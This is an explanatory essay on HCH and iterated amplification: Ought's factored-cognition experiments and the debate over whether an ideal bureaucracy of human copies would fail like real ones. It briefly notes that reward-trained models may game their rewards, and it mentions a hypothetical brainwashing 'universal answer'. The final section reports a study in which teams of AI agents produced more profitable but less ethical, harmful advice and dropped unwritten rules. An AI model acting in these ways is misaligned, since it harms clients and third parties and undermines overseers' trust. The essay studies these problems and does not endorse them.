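# Humans Consulting HCH: would an ideal bureaucracy of human copies fail as real ones do?

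## What is HCH, and how is it like a bureaucracy?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. The researcher Paul Christiano described it in 2016. In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates that same person with access to the same machine. The person can therefore hand parts of a question to copies of themselves, who can hand smaller parts to further copies, without limit. Iterated amplification, a proposed way of training AI on tasks too hard for people to do or judge, tries to approximate this ideal. HCH is much like a bureaucracy because the copies receive assignments, delegate and report back, and much of the argument about it is about whether it would fail in the ways bureaucracies do.

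### Hugh and his machine

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano 2016, reposted 2018) imagines a person, Hugh, with a machine that answers any question Q exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

People who think about advanced AI often appeal to what someone would conclude "on reflection", without saying how much reflection or with what help. Christiano offered HCH as the best way he then had to define "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, and added that it had plenty of problems. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes the idea as what Hugh would think about a topic if he thought about it for arbitrarily long.

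Nobody can build a perfect imitation of Hugh, so Christiano also defined versions that could be built. One uses an algorithm to predict what Hugh would say after consulting the same machine, and gives that prediction as its answer. Another uses reinforcement learning to train a system to give answers that Hugh, after consulting the machine, rates highly. A third uses a prediction market. None of these can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it, and Christiano did not know whether each could be as capable as that component. His hunch was that the reinforcement learning version probably could be and the others probably could not. He was just as unsure whether the answers would keep reflecting Hugh's judgment. These two goals conflict, because a more guarded Hugh gets less out of the system but is more likely to keep it true to his interests.

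### One question as a tree

HCH might never answer a question. Richard Kennaway, a commenter on the post, asked how the recursion stops if Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, since a perfect copy of Hugh will do the same, and so will the copy's copy. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that this strategy fails. Passing the question on unchanged creates an endless chain of copies in which no one does any work. Hugh does better if he answers what he can and splits up what he can't.

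Vaniver's example is a mathematical conjecture. Hugh can't prove it, but he sees that he could if he had three lemmas, or intermediate results, A, B and C. He puts each to the machine separately. The copy of Hugh who receives A can't prove it either, and asks for lemmas Aa, Ab and Ac. The copy who receives Aa sees how to prove it and sends back the proof. The copy working on A gets back some mixture of proofs, disproofs and failures, and either writes up a conclusion about A or asks something new. Once the Hugh at the top hears back about A, B and C, he answers the original question. Copies can also report that they made no progress, and they can pass down a record of the questions above them, in case A turns out to depend on B, B on C, and C on A. The process wastes a lot of work, because copies on different branches don't communicate and may prove the same lemma thousands of times.

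For this to end, each question Hugh asks has to be smaller than the one he received, in some ordering that can't go down forever. Without that, HCH isn't even well defined. Write f for the machine, as a rule that assigns an answer to every question, and H(Q, f) for what Hugh says to Q when he has machine f. The definition of HCH is then the requirement that

f(Q) = H(Q, f) for every question Q.

A rule that meets this requirement is a fixed point, meaning that if Hugh consults a machine that follows the rule, his own answers will match the rule too. If each question he asks the machine is smaller than the one he is answering, only one rule meets the requirement. Hugh answers the smallest questions without help, those answers determine his answers to the next smallest, and so on. But if Hugh always asks the machine the same question he was given and repeats its answer, the equation becomes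 f(Q) = f(Q), which any answer satisfies.

Some of the extra solutions are unpleasant. The commenter cousin_it imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer, which would be a consistent HCH. Christiano agreed, and said that if a bad solution exists, someone has to rule it out, since he wouldn't count on a training method to find the good one by luck.

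### What could a finite tree do?

The same commenter, cousin_it, asked what the hardest problem is that a limited version could solve, if each person had one day to think and ten queries, and the tree had ten levels in total. That tree has one person at the top and a billion at the bottom, and uses 1,111,111,111 person-days, or about 3 million person-years. Christiano guessed that this was in the ballpark of going from no calculus to general relativity, at least if copies may pass pointers, which are labels standing for longer texts. He said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it was less optimistic too, and replied that a day isn't long enough to get fluent in calculus. He also asked what a typical day would look like for the people at each level, which Christiano didn't answer in the thread.

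That's a fair question, and knowing that the copies work for a total of 3 million years does little to answer it. Nine-tenths of that time is spent at the bottom level, where each copy has one day to answer one question, has nobody to ask, and knows nothing about the larger task beyond the wording of that question. The Hugh at the top benefits from what the other billion copies have understood only as far as he can learn it from ten answers in a day.

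Zhu gives an argument for optimism based only on having enough time. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 could prove Fermat's last theorem from arithmetic in 2,000 years, and each drop of 20 points makes a person 100 times slower. Then someone with an IQ of 120 could do it in 2 billion years. Three more levels on cousin_it's tree would supply that many person-years. But the factor of 100 is an assumption, and the argument is about one person who thinks for a very long time and remembers it. Applying it to HCH requires assuming that a great many days of thought, each begun with no memory of the others, can achieve as much as one long life.

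That assumption is close to the idea of factored cognition. The research non-profit Ought set out to test it, and its *Factored Cognition* defines it as breaking sophisticated reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". A person working on one piece shouldn't need to know the whole. Rafael Harth, commenting on Christiano's post, wrote that HCH is a family of schemes, one for each choice of human and thinking time. He said that whether any human given an hour per question would yield superhuman answers depends on some version of the factored cognition hypothesis.

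### Strong HCH

The pointers in Christiano's guess belong to a variant called strong HCH. In the basic scheme, a copy receives only the information written out in the question and in the answers to his own queries. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives the example of a group asked to sort a list of a million items when each worker has only 15 minutes. The first worker can't be told what is on the list in that time.

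With pointers, the worker receives a label for the list instead. He can open it to read part of the list, or pass it on unopened, so he can direct work on material he never reads. Pointers can also refer to other copies. In basic HCH, a copy answers once and is gone. In strong HCH, Hugh can send a follow-up message to a copy he has already consulted, or give the pointer to a colleague, who can then question that copy too.

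Zhu describes strong HCH a little differently, with a shared external memory that every copy can read and write. Ought preferred data that no one can alter once written, because each worker's job is then simply to give the most helpful reply to whoever asked. In either version, the group can carry out any computation, with each person performing one step.

This matters for the calculus problem because Zhu thinks that basic HCH would struggle to design a rocket if Hugh had never learned calculus, whereas strong HCH could store what it learns outside any one head, with the people as workers in a larger system, "much like ants in an ant colony". He says he is unsure of the details. He also doesn't dwell on a problem with the comparison. If each Hugh carries out a step he doesn't understand, the reasoning happens in the stored program, and it is harder to call the result Hugh's enlightened judgment.

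Writers don't always mean the same thing by "HCH". By 2018 Christiano was using the term without a qualifier for the strong version, while most other people meant the basic one.

### From thought experiment to training method

Using a billion people to answer each question is impractical. Iterated amplification tries to get comparable answers from a single fast model by building up to them in rounds.

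Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) uses the example of a personal assistant. A human, H, first trains a model to do the job as H would. The model is no cleverer than H, but it is faster, and H can run many copies at once. H then does the job again with copies as helpers. One schedules the client's team meetings, another sorts out lunch, another balances the budget, and H puts the results together. Cotra calls this step amplification and compares it to a chief executive getting far more done in a day by delegating. The group makes better decisions than one copy of the model, but it is slow and takes a lot of computing power. In the next step, distillation, a new model learns to produce the group's results quickly. H then works with copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats.

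AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, improved in much the same way. Its network suggested moves, a slow search used those suggestions to look ahead and find better ones, and the network then learned to predict what the search would choose. But the search could use the rules of Go to determine who won, whereas in iterated amplification the only standard of a good answer is the way the human splits questions and combines the replies.

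The link to HCH is easiest to see if every imitation is perfect. The first model answers as Hugh would alone. The second answers as Hugh would with a layer of Hughs to consult, and the third as Hugh would with two layers beneath him. Each round adds a level to the tree. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for a human answering questions with access to a model M. Training pushes M towards Amp(M), and it has nothing left to correct when

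M = Amp(M),

which is the fixed-point equation for HCH again. Getting all the way there, Hubinger notes, would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Real imitation is imperfect, so each new level starts from whatever errors the last round left behind.

The result holds only if the model learns by imitation. If the amplified group trains it with rewards instead, the model may find ways to get them that no tree of Hughs would have thought of. Even a model trained by imitation learns only to give the tree's answers, and it may produce them through a different internal process, whichever one training happens to find.

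### The 2018 experiments

The first published test of the training loop came from OpenAI. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on five puzzles. A hand-written program took Hugh's place and split each question by a fixed rule, so the experiment involved no people.

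| Task | Question | How the program split it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k identical shuffles? | Do half the shuffles, then half again | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Evaluate the variables in its definition | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all the entries matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add | 10,000 |
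| Union find | Which label belongs to the cluster containing this point? | Find a point nearer the label and ask about that one | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another? | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

Four processes ran at the same time. The program answered sample questions with the model's help, and the researchers recorded each subquestion and final answer. A second network learned to predict the program's decisions. That network also took the program's place and generated many more question-and-answer pairs. The model learned from those pairs. Its answers were random at first. It learned to answer the questions that needed no help, which let it help with slightly harder ones. It then learned those, and so on to harder questions.

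The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained directly on the correct answers, at roughly twice the computation per question. Amplification needed much less supervision, with only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program for each task, whereas direct training used tens of millions of correct answers. So a model could learn the right answers from a target that kept changing, with no outside measure of success. The experiment did not test Hugh's role, and Christiano and colleagues said clearly that it did not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. In *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, OpenAI explained that using actual humans would have introduced complications, so it left that for later work.

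### The likeness to an office

Christiano and colleagues compared coordinating many copies to organizing a human team, and were encouraged that organizations often outperform individuals despite their problems. Zhu goes further, arguing that HCH can reproduce one person thinking for a long time, therefore a team of such people, then teams of teams, and so the intellectual output of any corporation or of an economy the size of the United States'. John Wentworth, a critic of HCH, called it "The Infinite Bureaucracy".

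HCH resembles a bureaucracy mostly in how tasks and reports move through it. Each member of the tree gets a short, bounded task from above, usually without the reasons behind it. He does a little of the work, delegates the rest, and sends up a report. His superior acts on the report without having seen what went into it, and no one sees all of the work.

Unlike the staff of a real bureaucracy, everyone in HCH is Hugh, with the same knowledge, habits and aims, and the copies differ only in the messages they have read. They draw no salary, and there is always another layer to delegate to. Answers arrive instantly from the asker's point of view, so sequential steps cause no delay. Christiano and colleagues say that copies of a trained model needn't work together efficiently, because if ten do 10% better than one, the next model still has something to learn from. They also say that nobody has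 to manage incentives, politics or conflicting preferences among these copies, since each is trained solely for the problem in front of it. Hugh has had no such training, and he has boredom and private wishes as well as good intentions. HCH also can't hire specialists, so if Hugh needs an accountant, he can only ask another Hugh to learn accounting.

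## What did Ought find when people split problems into small pieces?

Ought wanted to know whether people could split problems that, unlike OpenAI's 2018 puzzles, came with no rule for splitting them. It tested the factored cognition hypothesis with programmers, AI researchers and contractors in place of copies of Hugh. The participants were slow and often didn't finish, but the experiments were too small and rough to refute the hypothesis.

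### Ten minutes each

Ought's first large experiment was a programming relay, which Ben Goldhaber ran from September to November 2018. Buck Shlegeris, who also worked on OpenAI's puzzles, had proposed the relay. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both mathematical insight and working code. One of the easy problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The organizers estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

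In the relay, each player had ten minutes. The first player received only the problem, a shared document for notes and a shared code editor. When the time was up, someone who hadn't seen any of the work took over. The relay ended when a player computed an answer that Project Euler accepted.

The organizers recruited 103 volunteers, who started 40 problems. The chain grew to more than five people on 25 of these. The volunteers worked for 48 hours in total and solved four problems.

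People solved only four of the 40 problems, but the 48 hours of work averaged just 72 minutes per problem, which is within the range for one person working alone. Many chains stopped too early to tell whether the method had failed. Some were going well. People solved a problem called Prize Strings in three turns. Seven people made significant progress on Empty Chairs, and 13 turns on A Scoop of Blancmange produced an answer that was off by 0.00000001, which still counted as wrong.

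In the longest chain, 41 players spent almost seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. They made substantial progress, but their program had to track which digits a number contained, and one line wrongly marked the first digit as absent. The bug was still there when the last player finished, because each player's ten minutes was too little time to understand a program of that size and also find the mistake.

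Long notes caused trouble too. One player remembered finding a ten-page document, and said that on a few problems, reading the question and what others had tried took the whole turn. On another problem, players spent several turns cleaning up the notes and working out what to do next.

Players found some remedies on their own. They labelled their notes with square brackets and crossed things out so that the next person could see what to skip. The player who complained about the ten-page document got the most done when somebody had left a clear next step. One such step, writing a fast test for prime numbers, took ten minutes and didn't require understanding the full problem. In its end-of-year report, Ought (2018) also recommended using part of each turn to prepare the next one, and writing tests for the parts already done. Goldhaber later added that it helps to decide first what a subtask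 should return to the person who asked for it. This makes the subtask simpler to do and its result easier to combine with others.

Volunteers usually needed several attempts to learn that a good turn often meant making a small contribution and leaving the work tidy, and most of them played only a few times. Some couldn't have solved the problems alone either, so when a chain failed, it was hard to tell whether splitting the work was the cause. The organizers didn't rigorously compare relays with people working alone, and concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient.

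The relay is also a line, in which each player inherits everything that earlier players left behind, whereas HCH is a tree, in which a copy of Hugh sees only one question and the answers to whatever he asks. He doesn't have to read the ten-page document, but he also can't search it for something the asker forgot to mention.

### A harsher account and an early prediction

John Wentworth, the critic of HCH, heard about the relay from a participant. In his retelling, players spent their turns catching up, constantly repeated one another's work and made little cumulative progress. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth concluded that people had utterly failed to split the problems, and thought anyone who had worked at a company should expect this. He blames much of the failure on how hard it is to divide work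 so that each side knows what the other needs.

Wentworth thought his story basically matched the organizers' account, but the two differ. He said turns lasted five minutes, though he wasn't sure, and they actually lasted ten. The organizers described players building on earlier work in Prize Strings and improving one another's solutions in Empty Chairs, and did not mention a lone solver. Both accounts could be true if they describe different problems. But if the participant meant these games, "usually the same person" describes only four successes.

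Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who is more hopeful about HCH, had predicted a poor result before anyone played. Shlegeris's example was a problem about finding cubes whose digits can be rearranged to make other cubes, which he thought he could probably solve alone in five hours. Shah expected a relay to be more than 50 times slower, which would mean over 250 hours of work and 1,500 players, or about five times the labor that went into all 40 problems. Shah doubted that a relay would ever solve it unless one of the players was an expert who could do it in under ten minutes. He was more optimistic about a 45-minute problem, though he thought the fifth player might ignore the first four and work out the answer, which is close to what Wentworth's informant described.

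Shah didn't take the result as much evidence against HCH. He would have been considerably more optimistic about 30-minute turns, and he suspected that players could have done much better by agreeing on a protocol in advance. His view is reasonable, since a failure that both sides expected can't do much to settle their disagreement. But it leaves the awkward possibility that factored cognition works at a scale nobody can afford to test with people.

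### Trees of questions

Ought's other software, Mosaic, was closer to HCH. A user saw one question in a workspace and could ask subquestions, which other users answered without seeing anything else. Ought (2018) acknowledged that by the summer of 2018 people had tried it only informally and one at a time. In November and December, Ought held seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations.

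Even this small tree needed some administration. Ought had planned for a human manager to hand out the work, but the job was harder than expected, so a programmer automated it. Each workspace had a time budget, and a user who asked a subquestion could pass some of that time down. By the end of the year, participants still hadn't agreed whether someone with time left over should use it up or give it back. This problem is familiar from departmental budgets, and it arose here even though the participants shared a goal, had no salaries at stake and had only an hour to spend together.

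In all but one session, the participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. One person can answer such a question in 5 to 10 minutes. Ought estimated that the group needed at least one to two hours, or about 12 times as long, so they solved only a few in their hour-long sessions. Most sessions allowed 90 seconds per workspace, and Ought came to think this made the task needlessly hard. It preferred to limit how much each person could read and write instead, for example to 400 characters. It also introduced "oracles", users with full background information who answered the less interesting subquestions directly. This saved time, but it meant that some people in the tree had more than a little context.

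Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the same participants could learn to answer SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, but thought it probably hadn't reached the hard part yet.

### Checking answers instead of finding them

In March 2019, Ought switched from having people solve problems in pieces to having them judge other people's answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. If experts can already produce good answers, nobody needs to reproduce their work piece by piece. Splitting any interesting task had also required extremely large trees of subtasks.

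The new experiments gave a judge a question about a music review, such as what the critic thought of the album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts who had read it proposed different answers, one honest and the other meant to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Each question started another game, in which a different judge decided which expert's reply to trust, and so on until some judge chose without asking anything. The experts could lie about most things, but not about what the review said or where it said it.

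These trees also grew, and one ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments to 22 people, without reaching an answer. In response, Ought had the experts pick one branch to dispute and concede the rest. Ought had also hoped that people would find good strategies by trying to win, but many of the tactics they found worked only for this game. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably.

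### The film reviews

Ought then tried a simpler experiment, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

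The researchers analyzed 49 of these arguments and collected 2,722 judgments. They compared three versions: the claim alone, the claim with quotations, and the full argument with subclaims. For each version, they chose the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of accepted claims true.

| What judges evaluated | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
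|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judges who saw evidence did better than those who had to guess, so people with little context could spot some bad arguments. But the judges disagreed widely about individual steps, and the researchers had chosen the settings after seeing the data. With another plausible choice of settings, accuracy on the full arguments fell from 69% to 59%.

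The case for HCH depends on extra levels making answers better, but Ought's evidence was weakest on this point. The second and third rows differ by one true claim and one false one. Some judges of the full arguments could also read more text. Ought said it couldn't tell from its results whether the two versions differed significantly.

The errors are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and anyone who read the whole review could tell, because one of them was a college graduate and there were other hints throughout. Ought describes the pattern with probabilities. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text, then

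P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The quotation makes the claim look likely, although the rest of the review makes it very unlikely. But the second expert had only 200 characters for a rebuttal, and the relevant hints could be scattered over 5,000 characters.

In another argument, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was glad the film was spreading, but because of its artistic treatment of history rather than its politics. Judges didn't notice that the subclaims failed to establish the claim, and the second expert couldn't point this out because rebuttals had to be quotations. Ought proposed letting people rebut with claims of their own, which might fix the problem, but had not yet tried it.

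Ought's staff wrote the claims, knew what the experiment was for, and chose claims that suited arguments of this size, but the results were still mixed. Evans (2020), in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, presented the work as a way to learn whether iterated amplification and related proposals were viable. In a later comment on the announcement, Wei Dai said he found the experiments inconclusive and asked whether there had been any more, because he couldn't find any.

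### Language models take over

Ought said in a public question-and-answer session in August 2022 that choosing a suitable task had been about as hard as designing the method. When an experiment failed, the team often couldn't tell whether the task or the method was at fault. Ought said the findings seemed "brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task". It had since turned to building Elicit, an AI research assistant that splits questions about scientific papers into steps, which it regarded as an implementation of factored cognition.

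In *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), language models did the small tasks and human developers designed the splits. The developers ran a simple version on papers for which they had correct answers, looked through a record of every step to find the one that had gone wrong, changed it, and tried again.

One task was to determine whether a medical trial had used a placebo, or dummy treatment, and what it was. Elicit's existing method picked the most relevant paragraph and answered from that. It was right about whether there was a placebo in 71% of trials, while the new version was right in 98%. Correct descriptions of the placebo rose from 25% to 65%, though this test covered only 20 trials. On a second task, judging how well patients had kept to their treatment, accuracy rose from 53% to 70%. The method developed for that task also raised accuracy on questions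 about language-processing papers from 38% to 69%.

These are large improvements, but not all of the gain came from splitting the problems. For the placebo question, the developers had the model reason much as they did themselves, by listing the groups in the trial, describing each and considering whether any looked like a placebo group. They also had it check every paragraph separately, which produced nearly all the improvement. A simple search for words like "placebo" reached 94% on the same question, although it described the placebo correctly only 10% of the time. For the language-processing papers, choosing better paragraphs raised accuracy to 55%, and the rest of the gain came from showing the model worked examples, which isn't a form of splitting.

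Reppert and colleagues said that their splits mostly helped the model make better use of long documents. A model that reads long documents well needs that help less. The experiment also left out what makes HCH hard, which is that Hugh has to find the splits himself, at every level, for questions whose answers nobody can look up.

In September 2023, Ought's board, which included Christiano and Evans, announced that it had spun off Elicit as a separate company. Elicit had raised $9 million and had more than 200,000 users a month. Most of the staff had moved there, and Ought (2023) expected to do little itself for the next few years, though it might resume operations if Elicit made money for its investors.

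## Does context get lost even when everyone shares one goal?

Context probably does get lost, because people who want the same thing still have to find out what the others know. Wentworth thinks this is the main reason bureaucracies fail, and he expects HCH to fail the same way. Wei Dai, Shah and others reply that HCH has advantages no office has, including free labor and staff who all want the same thing. These arguments drew on experience and economic theory, but in 2026 researchers led by Anthropic measured something similar in teams of AI agents. With one of Anthropic's models, the teams did more for their clients than a single agent, but often dropped rules that nobody had written into the subtasks.

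### The shortage of good interfaces

Wentworth has worked in and around organizations that were trying to grow, and he says most people in bureaucracies are decent and trying to help. So he doesn't expect HCH to do much better than an office just because every copy of Hugh means well. He put this most harshly in 2022, when he also said his considered opinions are usually kinder.

A commenter named Chris suggested that bureaucracies fail because subordinates have to do whatever the boss says, whereas Hugh weighs the reports he gets back and decides for himself. Wentworth replied that junior staff in real offices also make many judgment calls, because instructions never cover every case, just as judges do when a law is ambiguous, and that a lot of information travels back up. He gave the example of government intelligence agencies, which, much like HCH, exist to inform the decisions of someone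 at the top. As far as he knows, they are no less dysfunctional than other bureaucracies.

Wentworth blames a shortage of good interfaces. An interface is the boundary between two subtasks, including what each side must tell the other. Production lines have good ones, since a worker who fits car doors needn't know how the engine works. But somebody had to find those divisions, and Wentworth thinks people are bad at finding new ones. If anyone could do it reliably, he says, there would be a lot of money in it. HCH needs good divisions at every level, because Hugh has to split a problem and his copies then have to split the pieces. One piece that nobody can split may ruin the answer.

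Wentworth gives the example of a business owner who knows what a deal is for but needs a lawyer to supply the law, while the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants. He expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a much better contract than the two of them together, even though businesses have had centuries and plenty of financial reason to fix this problem. In HCH, a Hugh who reads up on contracts also has to guess what the Hugh who asked him would care about.

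An engineer who replied to Wentworth had seen the same thing on design teams. Ten people could design a better product than any of them could alone, but only if they constantly explained things to each other until everyone understood much of everyone else's work. This was necessary because "all abstractions are leaky", meaning that any simple description of one part leaves out details that matter to people working on other parts. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser was to change the algorithm, which only someone who knew about both would see. The engineer thought the project would collapse if 100 people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

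Research on organizations supports part of this. Heath and Staudenmayer argued in *Coordination Neglect* (2000) that people think more about dividing work than about recombining it. People also communicate too little, because someone who knows a thing struggles to see it from the perspective of someone who doesn't, and specialists from different fields have the most trouble. Hugh's copies all start with the same training, so HCH would avoid the worst of this. But a copy who has worked on a question all day still has to explain it to one who hasn't. Shah wrote that this is hard "even between two copies of me" if only one knows the answer.

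People do divide some enormous jobs successfully. Another commenter listed chip factories, military operations and the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. These examples are weaker evidence for HCH than they seem, because many of the people involved have years to learn how the parts fit together, while a copy of Hugh may have only a day.

### Shared interests and free labor

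Wei Dai is himself skeptical of HCH, but he thought Wentworth was relying on intuitions about real institutions without explaining why they should still apply. Even well-meaning staff have different interests, and they cost money, so institutions have to economize on them. The human copies in HCH don't have different interests or cost money. Wei Dai asked whether coordination would still be scarce if anyone could cheaply add more coordinators.

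Wei Dai's main reason came from economics. Economists try to explain why large firms exist, or why markets waste resources, with models in which the participants want different things. He said that if everyone in those models wanted the same thing, most or all of the waste would go away, and it would be hard to explain why people work in big hierarchical firms instead of as independent contractors.

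Wentworth read some of the same research but came to a different conclusion. Organizations have to work out which contributions led to a good or bad result, which he calls credit assignment. He thinks the information this provides matters at least as much as the incentives, which economists usually focus on. For example, a manager can learn from the price of steel how badly other people need it, which is useful even if they all share a goal.

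A third commenter gave an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted each other to be honest, but they spent hours each week negotiating what was safe. Then they began charging themselves $1 per microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, and let everyone do as they liked. To set the price, they estimated what an infection would cost each housemate, added up the costs and divided by a million. After that, they spent far less time negotiating, although nobody's goals had changed.

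Wei Dai accepted that prices help people who trust each other. He said that people with different interests distort prices to benefit themselves, and that HCH can do a lot of tedious calculation because its labor is free. Wentworth doubted that labor is the limit. If more coordinators would solve the problem, he said, institutions should be spending far more of their budgets on them. He admitted that they may spend less because managers avoid hiring people who would compete with them for influence.

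Neither Wei Dai nor Wentworth had direct evidence about HCH. Wei Dai asked how anyone could know from real institutions what would go wrong in one where nobody was trying to take credit. Wentworth said he had worked at startups of about 20 people where most seemed to share the goal, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. That's a fair answer, though it depends on one person's impressions of a few companies. Wei Dai's economic models assume that people want different things, so we can use them to explain how conflicting goals cause waste, but not to estimate how much waste would remain if everyone shared one goal.

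### One protocol for every copy

Shah's hopes depend partly on preparation. In an ordinary office, every employee has to learn how to divide work, write instructions and report back, so the cost of training grows with the staff. In iterated amplification, the same model does every job, so people would only need to develop a protocol and teach it once, and could develop a much more sophisticated one on the same budget. Wentworth accepted this argument, but said that if HCH depends on it, HCH's proponents should give it a more central role and make testing such protocols on humans a high priority. The players in Ought's relay mostly had to invent their protocols as they went along.

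Like Christiano and colleagues, Shah is thinking of agents trained only to do the task, with none of a person's other desires. Wentworth asked why a model that imitates humans would be any different from humans. Shah replied that even copies with human desires would have less politics, because they would be identical. He agreed that how to get a model that is only trying to do the task is an open question, and said he thinks this is the hard part.

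Size is another difference. Shah pointed out that if each agent can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification and distillation approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) agents, which could use strategies that no human organization can. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies' problems seem to get worse as they grow, and that people could defend any idea by supposing it works differently at some untried size. Shah agreed that size is a reason for hope only if larger groups do at least slightly better than smaller ones, and that this improvement has to come mostly from the other advantages.

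Shah and Wentworth came closer to agreeing when they pictured copies of themselves. Shah thought a coalition of Shahs would do much better than one, given time to get used to a protocol and improve it. Wentworth thought a small team of Wentworths would do far better than he does alone, and that having more copies available would basically be fine, mainly because the team wouldn't use very many. He expected most of the copies to politely refuse to take part in HCH as soon as they saw it. He also warned that most people probably think a bureaucracy of themselves would avoid the usual failures, and that most of them are probably wrong.

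### Can Hugh find out what he should be asking?

A commenter named Joe thought that Wentworth's argument mostly showed that HCH would be inefficient, and that this mattered little because HCH was never meant to be efficient. It could spend more than 99% of its time making its answers robust. Hugh could forward a hard question, without splitting or changing it, to something like a scientific community, where many teams try different approaches, criticize each other and fail more often than they succeed. Copies could ask about anything ambiguous and follow pointers back up the tree for context. Joe also suggested replacing Hugh with a hand-picked team. He wasn't sure that HCH could solve every kind of problem, but he saw no strong reason to expect it to give a wrong answer rather than admit its limits.

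Wentworth replied that more checking doesn't help someone who can't judge the checks. If Hugh knows too little about a field to tell real expertise from "prestigious fakery", he probably also knows too little to identify the people who can. Joe's rival teams are all made up of Hughs, but the Hugh at the top still has to decide which team's report to believe.

Wentworth didn't think forwarding the whole question would help much either. Hugh's wording is already a stand-in for what he wants to know. In software companies, Wentworth said, a boss can explain the whole problem in reasonable detail and the engineers may still solve the wrong one. Only the Hugh at the top knows what he meant, so if the first copies misunderstand him, the copies below them will work on the wrong question too.

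Joe suggests that copies ask about ambiguities, which would catch some of these mistakes, and Hugh should be better than a stranger at guessing what another Hugh meant. But a copy will only ask if he notices that the question could mean two things, and the copies are likely to overlook the same things.

Wentworth also complained that whenever someone finds a problem with HCH, its defenders say the humans inside can just deal with it. Before anyone relied on the scheme, he wanted a full list of what those humans would have to do. Joe replied that of course nobody has such a list, and that if people could write one, they probably wouldn't need a human in the system. Since people had found a remedy for every problem so far, he was pretty confident that his dream team would find the same remedies or better ones, given a couple of weeks and access to HCH.

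Wentworth thought this was roughly the crux. If Hugh doesn't know the right questions, he can't tell by watching HCH whether it is missing them. So if the dream team can't work out beforehand what to guard against, Wentworth didn't expect them to work it out with HCH either: "The cognitive labor cannot be delegated." He acknowledged that people have the same trouble with their own reasoning, but said that in that case they have no alternative.

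That conclusion is too strong. People often fail to think of a question but immediately see that it matters when someone else raises it, which is one reason writers show drafts to colleagues. Copies of Hugh who had spent the day on different material could raise such questions for him, but they couldn't assure him that they had thought of everything. Joe's plan works only if Hugh would recognize the important questions once he saw them, and neither Joe nor Wentworth had a way to find out how often he would.

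Joe thought the comparison with bureaucracies was a better argument against iterated amplification than against HCH, because a system that people actually have to train doesn't have the resources for such elaborate checking.

### Teams of AI agents

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks. Every agent in a team had the same overall goal and ran on the same model, which in the main experiments was Anthropic's Opus 4.1 from 2025.

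Ten of the tasks were for an imaginary consulting firm. The researchers based them on cases where US federal agencies had taken action against companies, so the most profitable advice was often harmful. The agents had roles such as research director, cost analyst and web search intern, and they emailed each other until one of them wrote a proposal for the client. The single agent received a list of the roles and simulated the discussion by itself. Seven AI models graded the proposals for business value and for "ethics", meaning how well the proposals followed principles Anthropic publishes for its models.

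In the other two tasks, a manager agent divided a programming job among coding agents. One job was to recommend news articles in a setting where false stories tended to get more views. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

On average, the teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics. In the consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals usually got very high ethics scores, but without the refusals the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical, although the raters were crowdworkers and each proposal had only one rater.

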